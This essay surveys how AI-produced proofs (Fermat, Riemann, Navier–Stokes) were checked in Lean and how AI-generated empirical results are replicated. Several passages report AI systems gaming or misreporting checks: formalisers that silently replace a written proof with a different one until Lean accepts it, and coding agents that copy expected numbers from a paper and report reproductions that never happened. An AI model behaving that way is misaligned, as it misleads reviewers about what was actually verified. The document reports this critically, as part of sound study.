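In September, between the first bug reports and the release of the new checkers, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been leading a project to produce one since 2024, with a five-year, £1 million grant. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

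The first attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded with a platform that mapped which statements depended on which and described each one in plain language, so an agent could see what to prove next and find what others had done. The people in charge gave only brief instructions about priorities. The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof.

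Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. Since nobody knew what AI-written code might do when it ran, he put it in a *sandbox* on his own machine, isolated from his other files. The machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he told the company that he could make no claims about it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where he compiled it. A tool called `comparator` confirmed that the theorem was the one stated in Mathlib. Because of the recent bugs, Buzzard also asked an agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He found nothing suspicious in the hundred or so lines it returned. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code was plainly developing the mathematics that the proof needed.

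Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so the check could hardly make him more confident. He said that the new version added nothing to the mathematics, but he was impressed that AI agents had formalised thousands of pages of research from start to finish. This suggested that mathematicians could soon have new work formalised as they produced it.

People have not become any faster at reading the results. Mathlib's maintainers do not accept AI reviews, and about 3,000 proposed additions to the library are still open. None of the 13 million lines can currently go into Mathlib. The code can still support the theorem, but other mathematicians will find it hard to reuse.

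### The Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat formalisation followed a proof that specialists had studied for thirty years, whereas Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on the problem with Claude in earnest on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. They made a breakthrough on 15 November, finding a way to combine several existing methods, and reached a more general theorem the next day. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, he released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

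Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", Mint reported. International Business Times pointed out in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that his note did not say which version of Claude he had used, although AGMAI asks companies to publish the model's name, among other things.

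Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria and announced the answers on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of his own checks, and several news outlets summarised it.

The first criterion is that the formal statement be correct. This was unusually easy to check because the statement was short and other people had written it before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function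 has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined this statement. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Other theorems are much harder to state. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. This is some evidence because if one of the sporadic groups had the wrong definition, the list would probably be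 missing a group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. A specialist's reading would be stronger evidence, since some wrong definitions might make the theorem easier to prove.

The second criterion is that the code compiles. A Lean project records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, so others can compile it independently, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland's record includes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection. It reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported file exactly, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. This made it very unlikely that anyone had tampered with a particular copy.

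The third criterion is that the code proves the intended statement, not another one with the same name. Volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, so that nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. They then used two tools, `comparator` and a comparison function in con-leche, to confirm that his theorem matched the statement in that file exactly. Sutherland confirmed five main theorems in this way, including a generalised version of the hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), this version covers a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

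The fourth criterion is that the proof be valid and not exploit a fault in Lean. Sutherland found that the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Volunteers ran the checkers on the exported file, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them. The table combines the joint statement with the reports in Sutherland's record.

| Checker | What sets it apart | Result by 22 November |
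|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The one built into Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules one by one; two of Sutherland's further runs unfinished |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Proved consistent, relative to set theory | Accepted the whole proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Proved to follow con-leche's algorithm, in Rust | Accepted |
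| lean4lean | Modelled on the official kernel; own verification unfinished | Accepted every module, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at roughly zero. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

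Claude wrote con-leche, the proof of con-leche's consistency and much of the Riemann proof, which could be a concern because a model tends to miss its own mistakes. The objection would be serious if Claude had merely read the Riemann proof and approved it. But con-leche applies fixed rules, and a kernel that people wrote before Claude existed accepted its consistency proof. Chris Bailey's checker, Nanoda, also accepted the Riemann proof. For the proof to be wrong, Claude would have to have made a mistake that several programs by different authors all happened to accept, or found a flaw in each program. The Collatz episode shows that finding a flaw in each is possible with two checkers. With five, two of them proved correct, that possibility is hard to take seriously without some sign that it happened.

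Checking the certificate also did not require trusting Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in announcing a famous result that week. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check, and many people did. Readers should discount claims by interested parties, and by that standard this is about as good as evidence from a company can be.

### Whether a computer proof is partly an experiment

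Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases, which took over a thousand hours of computer time to check.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. His reasoning was roughly that mathematicians had traditionally come to know theorems through proofs they could *survey*, meaning read through and take in, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. In his view, they believed it because they believed the machine had run the right program without a fault, and their evidence for that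 was empirical, like a physicist's evidence that an instrument works. He concluded that their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical too.

Tymoczko imagined Martians who admire a brilliant mathematician called Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can follow. Later he claims to have verified results by arguments too long for anyone else to read, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that people had good evidence that computers were reliable and no such evidence for Simon's methods.

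One reply to Tymoczko is that ordinary proofs also depend on empirical evidence. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers on paper trusts her memory and her written notes, and anyone who uses the classification of finite simple groups trusts the work of many people they don't know. This is true, but it extends Tymoczko's point to ordinary proofs rather than refuting it.

Tyler Burge gave a deeper reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what someone needs in order to acquire a belief from what justifies it. A student needs eyesight to read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but her eyesight is not part of her justification for believing the theorem. Burge thought something similar held for testimony. Unless people have a reason for doubt, they are entitled to accept what they understand someone to be presenting as true,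 without first needing evidence that the source is reliable. He extended this to computers, whose output can convey the results of reasoning much as another person's words do. On this view, someone can know a theorem from a computer proof without empirical justification, even though the computer could have been wrong.

Burge's view works best when nobody has a particular reason for doubt. By November 2026 people had several such reasons. The kernel had recently accepted a false proof, an AI system had written the new one, and its own author did not understand all of it. The community removed these doubts with the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind, such as repeated runs on different machines, programs by different authors and a comparison of 61.5 billion bytes. Burge could answer that such evidence only removes a reason for doubt, and that the original entitlement still provides the justification.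 That position is consistent, but the entitlement then plays a very small part, because nobody would have certified the proof without the tests.

Tymoczko's description therefore seems closer to what happened, but it needs some updating. When Breitner proved con-leche consistent, he turned part of an empirical question, whether a checker's rules could let a false proof through, into a mathematical one. Whether the compiler translated the program properly and the processor ran it as designed is still an empirical question, which people answer by rerunning the check on another machine.

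## When the computer-checked proof and the written paper differ

AI companies often publish a mathematical result both as a paper for people to read and as Lean code for a computer to check. For the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026, the code differs from the paper's proof in at least two places, although readers naturally assume that it gives the same proof in more detail.

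### Finding a proof and translating one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called *autoformalisation*. In *proof-finding*, someone has already stated a theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI system has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, perhaps using a written proof as a guide. In *faithful translation*, the system has to turn a written text into Lean so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. Lean can confirm that proof-finding has succeeded, but it can't confirm that a translation is faithful, because it checks only the code and never compares it with the text. Yet only a faithful translation can show that the argument in a paper is right.

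Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stating that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1. When x is 0, the faulty factorisation gives −1, whereas the original polynomial gives 1.

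When they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this proof in Lean, it worked out the correct factorisation and returned code that compiled. Anyone who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

A system translating a correct proof into Lean can also replace it with a different one. One written proof showed that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least 0. It changed coordinates to make A diagonal, which turns the total into a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean version instead added up the squares of A's own entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gets 9 + 1 and the Lean proof gets 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both totals are 10, but Lean checked only the second method.

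Such substitutions are to be expected if a developer tells a system to keep revising its code until Lean accepts it. The system succeeds whether it repairs a mistake in the written proof or replaces the proof altogether. If the written argument can't be repaired, the system can succeed only by finding another.

A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written proof is also correct, because it rules out the possibility that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues say that it reveals nothing about whether the written proof is correct, which is slightly too strong. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 60 have sound proofs, 20 have faulty proofs of true theorems and 20 claim to prove something false. If an AI system finds Lean proofs for all 80 true theorems, a paper that comes with one has a 75% chance of containing a sound proof, up from 60%. That is still far below the near-certainty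 that Lean provides for the theorem.

### OpenAI's announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter rather than separate molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he could not show that a smooth flow stays smooth. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* recounts that nobody else could either for ninety years. The alternative is a *blow-up*, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its million-dollar problems and listed four statements, A to D, any of which would settle it. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows last, while proving C or D would show that they can break down, either in ordinary infinite space or in a space that repeats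 periodically.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, stretching as its core shrinks and speeds up. The fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

The group that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 AI agents using an internal model that OpenAI described as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI released the Lean code and a 166-page paper, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

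The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, Quanta Magazine reported. It was good reason to believe the theorem, but it did not establish that the paper's written proof was sound. OpenAI described the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which, taken literally, covers the theorems but not necessarily the arguments used to prove them.

### Four derivatives or five

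Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison on 6 October. One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about the equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), where N means differentiating in one fixed direction. In the paper, a bound on F and its first m + 4 derivatives gives a bound on the solution φ and its first m derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

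The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any smooth function on the torus is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k.

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^−(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can enlarge that wave by a factor of about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m.
4. What remains is at most about |k|^−3.

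In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r. That sum is finite, so this step of the paper's method works. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with |k|^−4, which also converges but requires one more derivative of F.

Lean has therefore verified a weaker lemma than the one in the paper, but the mismatch is no reason to think the paper's lemma is false. For a function with bounds on derivatives of every order, requiring one more derivative may make no difference. But a mathematician who could bound only four extra derivatives in her own problem would need the paper's version and could not cite the Lean code for it.

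The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound easily implies the other. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature, while the code uses a simpler case of that theorem and a different inequality. In one respect the code proves more, because its bound holds at every moment and the paper's only at *almost* every moment.

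Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in OpenAI's paper, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hansen said much the same to the Hindustan Times for its article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Two correct proofs would be welcome, since a second can bring new ideas, but Lean has checked only one. The article, which appeared after a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, mentions no corrected version of the paper or the code.

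There may be more mismatches, and two examples are not enough to tell how much of the paper the code leaves unconfirmed. After a preliminary look at OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, Bastounis and colleagues thought substantial mismatches were very likely there too. Readers also cannot assume that the Lean proofs in OpenAI's batch of 722 manuscripts follow the written arguments. Similarly, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem does not certify the 1995 account that its agents worked from.

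### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". It rests on an example in which a textbook author picks, from a long list, an equation involving a number n and several unknowns. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

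The remark is school algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists. If the equation is 2x = n, there is no solution when n is 1, so N is 1 and r is 1/2. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so N does not exist and r is undefined. A common Lean definition of "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when there is no such number. An AI system that used this definition would get r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark about a number that the author never defined. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

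To know when to refuse, the translator has to know whether N exists. No program can decide this for every equation on the list. The task is even harder than the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing showed no program can answer in all cases. Suppose a device could answer it. The translator could use the device to check whether any particular equation has a solution, trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n for which there is none. But if every n has a solution, the search never ends. The theorem shows that no other method avoids this problem when the equations have nine or more unknowns.

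Adding layers makes the definition harder still, as in "the smallest n such that, for every z, the equation has a solution". Each new layer moves the question up one level in a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. A translator that was always right, however many layers there were, would have to solve problems at every level. Bastounis and colleagues use "any computational problem" to mean any problem at one of these levels.

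### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies to a translator that must give a correct answer for every possible text. It does not rule out one that sometimes outputs "I don't know", as Bastounis and colleagues recognise. Readers may still be able to check a given translation. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but a programmer can easily prove that a program which counts down from ten will stop.

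The theorem is also no reason to prefer human translators, since nobody has a method that decides in every case whether N exists. It arguably makes translation look harder than it is, because a translator could write "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" in Lean without knowing whether N exists. The added condition exposes a gap in the textbook, which would be useful to a reviewer, although a strict critic could call the translation unfaithful because the textbook author did not state that condition.

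GPT-6 Astra pointed to each of the Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked about the passages concerned. They then worked through the mathematics themselves, which was delicate and very time-consuming. The mismatches did not depend on any unsolvable problem, so the difficulty of this manual work is a better reason for concern than the theorem. Few readers will do it for 166 pages, let alone for hundreds of manuscripts.

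Developers have tried using AI systems to make the comparison, with poor results so far. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Lean users soon objected. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry, the system had apparently proved only results already in Mathlib.

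A company could translate the Lean proof back into English and publish that instead of the original paper. Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that somebody would still have to check the translation. But the translation would at least be an attempt to explain the proof that Lean had checked, so a mistake in it would be in the explanation rather than the proof.

### What is left for reviewers

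Once people have vetted the formal statement and Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer no longer has to decide whether the main theorem is true, which makes the job easier than usual. Bastounis and colleagues still want the written proof to undergo the same peer review as any other, and that seems right.

The lemmas deserve attention first, because other mathematicians may use them in their own proofs. If the paper lists the Lean theorem that corresponds to each lemma, a reviewer can compare the two statements without reading either proof. A specialist who needed twenty minutes for each of 120 lemmas would finish in 40 hours. Where the statements match, the lemma is true even if the paper's proof of it is faulty. The reviewer can then concentrate on the lemmas whose statements differ and the arguments that connect them. Developers could help by having their systems record each place where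 the code differs from the paper, since a reviewer would want to know about any error that a system fixed without reporting it.

The written argument also has to teach people something. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who said OpenAI's paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. Both comments date from the first two weeks. Lean cannot help much with this, because a proof can be valid at every step without showing a reader why it works.

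Reviewers must also check whether a paper credits earlier work. Most experts leave the external force out of the Navier–Stokes problem because they expect it to make no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might make the equations break down, Scientific American reported. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took up their approach and on 15 August 2026 proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

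OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It acknowledges their priority on the forced Euler equations and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Buckmaster accused the company of turning to the problem because of his work and of pressing him over how to publish. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". A Lean file cannot settle this dispute because it records the steps of a proof but not where the ideas came from.

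A computer check can show when a proof existed. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof passed Lean on 22 August. Buckmaster was still planning to rewrite the AI-written text, which he called "the most horrendous" he had seen. He published on 8 September with an apology for the state of the papers and said outside pressure had forced him to release them early. If mathematicians get full credit as soon as their code compiles, they will have less reason to write a readable paper, and reviewers may have to insist on one.

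## Replication of empirical and computational results

A mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but an experimental report does not. Suppose an engineer measures 19.8, 20.1 and 20.4 degrees in an office and reports an average of 20.1. Lean can confirm the average, but not that the thermometer works. Even with a good thermometer, three readings from one room on a mild day would be poor evidence about the whole building in winter. Most of science depends on facts about instruments and samples, so it has no counterpart to a proof checker. Cory-Wright notes that no single framework can verify every scientific claim.

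Researchers can instead repeat the work. What they learn depends on how much of the original study they keep.

### What each kind of repetition rules out

A researcher who reproduces a result reuses the original data and code. If she gets the same number, she knows that the authors didn't copy it wrongly or take it from an outdated version of the analysis. The code or data could still contain a fault, like the one in the invented hip-surgery study. A failed reproduction doesn't prove that the authors made a mistake. Western University of Health Sciences' *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* lists other possible causes, including incomplete documentation, a different computing environment and an error by the person doing the rerun.

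Researchers can also analyse the same data differently, for instance by leaving out extreme values or adjusting for age. A result is *robust* if it holds under reasonable changes of this kind. If it doesn't, it may depend on a choice the authors made for no strong reason, or because it gave the answer they wanted.

To test whether a result was due to luck, researchers need new data. If there is no real effect, a second study will still find a statistically significant effect in the same direction about 2.5% of the time. If the second study is large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a successful replication multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 36 (90% divided by 2.5%), and a failed one divides them by about ten.

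This calculation assumes that the two studies don't share a flaw. If people misunderstand a survey question, they will probably misunderstand it again when the survey is repeated. The result will then replicate even though the researchers have misinterpreted it.

### How often published results hold up

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result. Mo cites this figure as evidence that researchers were failing to verify results even before AI agents.

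A project called SCORE has since covered the social and behavioural sciences more widely. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, paid for it, and 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers that appeared in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and tested samples of these in several ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the main results:

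| Question | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors make their data available? | 600 | 24% did |
| Does the same analysis of the same data give the same result? | 143 | 54% precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Do other analysts draw the same conclusion from the same data? | 100 | 74% of reanalyses did |
| Does a study with new data find the effect? | 164 | 49% did |

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a result as approximately reproduced if the effect was within 15% of the original or the P value within 0.05. Of the papers with shared data and code, 91% reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% of those for which analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

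In the robustness study, at least five analysts worked on each paper and chose their own methods. Only 34% of their reanalyses gave almost the same effect size as the original, although most led to the same conclusion. About a quarter showed no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% showed the opposite effect.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the replications with new data. Most had samples large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original one, so small samples do not explain the failures. The effects were usually smaller than originally reported. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variation it explains fell from about 6% to 1%.

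Selection probably explains part of this drop. The median original study had 206 observations, and at that sample size a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, only studies that overestimate it will pass this threshold, and journals mostly publish significant results. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate only positive results, so they expected some decline.

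Reanalysing the same data can't correct for this, because the luck is in the data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports that in reanalyses of published papers, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, and the median effect was 99% of its published size. This is somewhat reassuring for economists and political scientists, but it isn't evidence that the effects would be as large in a new sample.

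Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for a successful replication in SCORE, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the criterion. A replication can also fail because the world has changed since the original study. They give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to provoke a political reaction. Someone repeating it now has to choose between Obama and the current president, and may choose wrongly. For these two reasons, SCORE does not show that half of social science is false.

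Across SCORE, different measures of a paper's credibility were also only weakly related, so a successful rerun is a poor guide to whether new data will support the finding. Human forecasts were a better guide, and two methods of collecting them predicted replication outcomes with 76% and 78% success. None of three automated systems predicted these outcomes consistently, but the programme began in 2019, and current AI systems might do better.

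### AI agents that rerun published papers

Even a simple rerun can cost hundreds of dollars in a specialist's time, which makes it an obvious job for an AI system. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this at seven events in 2024. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a social-science paper, look for errors in its code and propose robustness checks. They randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal supervision.

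The teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, the teams with an AI assistant 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The difference between the first two figures is unimportant. It matters more that the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams, because just rerunning the code would not reveal these errors.

The 37% is already out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%. Codex often failed for practical reasons, such as missing software or code that looked for files in a folder on the author's own computer.

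These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that had come out identically three times when people ran the code, because they wanted to measure the agents' ability rather than the quality of the papers. The agents do not seem to have simply remembered the answers. When the researchers removed identifying details from the files and asked the agents which paper the files came from, Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11% of papers, and Codex for none.

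Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time when they did not have the published paper. When they were given the paper, Claude Code recognised it only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. An agent that does this is worse than no checker, because it reports a successful reproduction that never happened. Alizadeh and colleagues could also nudge agents into looking for an analysis that matched the published result by changing the wording of a prompt.

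A journal could avoid much of this by withholding the paper until the agent has produced its numbers, then comparing them with the paper's in a separate step. The journal would still need someone to look for errors in the code.

### An enzyme, a training method and a data analysis

AI-generated findings differ in how easily others can test them. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating DNA sequences beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

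The arrangement, which Anthropic named ART, resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory experiments by Anthropic's scientists suggest that ART may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what it does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

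A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. The group had not published this, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed to have discovered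 only the repeating pattern beside it.

Other scientists can test the biology without settling this dispute. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats, and another laboratory can redo the experiments. Mestre's account lends the finding some support, since his group apparently saw the same thing. But according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he said the group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Claude supposedly found by itself, so his account is weaker evidence than a replication.

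No laboratory experiment can show whether Claude found the pattern unaided. Repeating the search offline with another company's model would help a little, provided that the company trained the model before the announcement and never received the Copenhagen drafts. If that model also found ART, Claude could have found it without the drafts, though it might still have used them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a task on which success is much easier to measure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception or sycophancy out of small language models. An agent would propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on one processor and get a score from a separate program. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

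(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

Chen and colleagues could test the agents' methods without judging how well the agents had reasoned. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The researchers then chose one method per fault and found that it also worked on larger models and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations.

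The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, but Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' reported scores was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of two points (standard deviation), the highest would be about five points too high by chance. A new test of the winning method removes this advantage.

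Outsiders can repeat the main experiments because the code is public and each training run is short. They would need Anthropic's help to repeat one further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the safety audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Successful replication would confirm that the methods improve scores on these tests, but not that they make a model behave better in everyday use. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training.

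An analysis of public data is even easier to repeat. Suppose an AI agent downloads a city's accident records and reports that streets with a new type of cycle lane have 18% fewer accidents per kilometre. It publishes its code, and anyone can run it in a minute and get 18%. A sceptic counts accidents per cyclist instead and finds a difference of only 3%, because the city had put the new lanes on quiet streets. If other cities also put theirs on quiet streets, a replication with their records might well give 18% again. Someone who knows the streets could find this flaw faster than someone with more data.

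### Testing a finding without asking who made it

Readers of an AI-generated paper often cannot rely on its author's reputation, and they can no longer infer much from polished writing. A second laboratory can repeat the work without relying on either, so replication may seem the best check on AI-generated findings. Mo supports part of this reasoning with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at a claim and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists could accept the structure without trusting dreams because they could test it. People could likewise test an AI system's ideas in the usual way, even if they do not know how it produced them.

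A successful replication was also stronger evidence than passing peer review in the earlier examples. It multiplied the odds that an effect was real by 36, while passing peer review multiplied the odds that a paper was sound by 4.5. If a finding starts with odds of 1 to 9, one successful replication raises them to 4 to 1, whether a human or an AI produced the finding.

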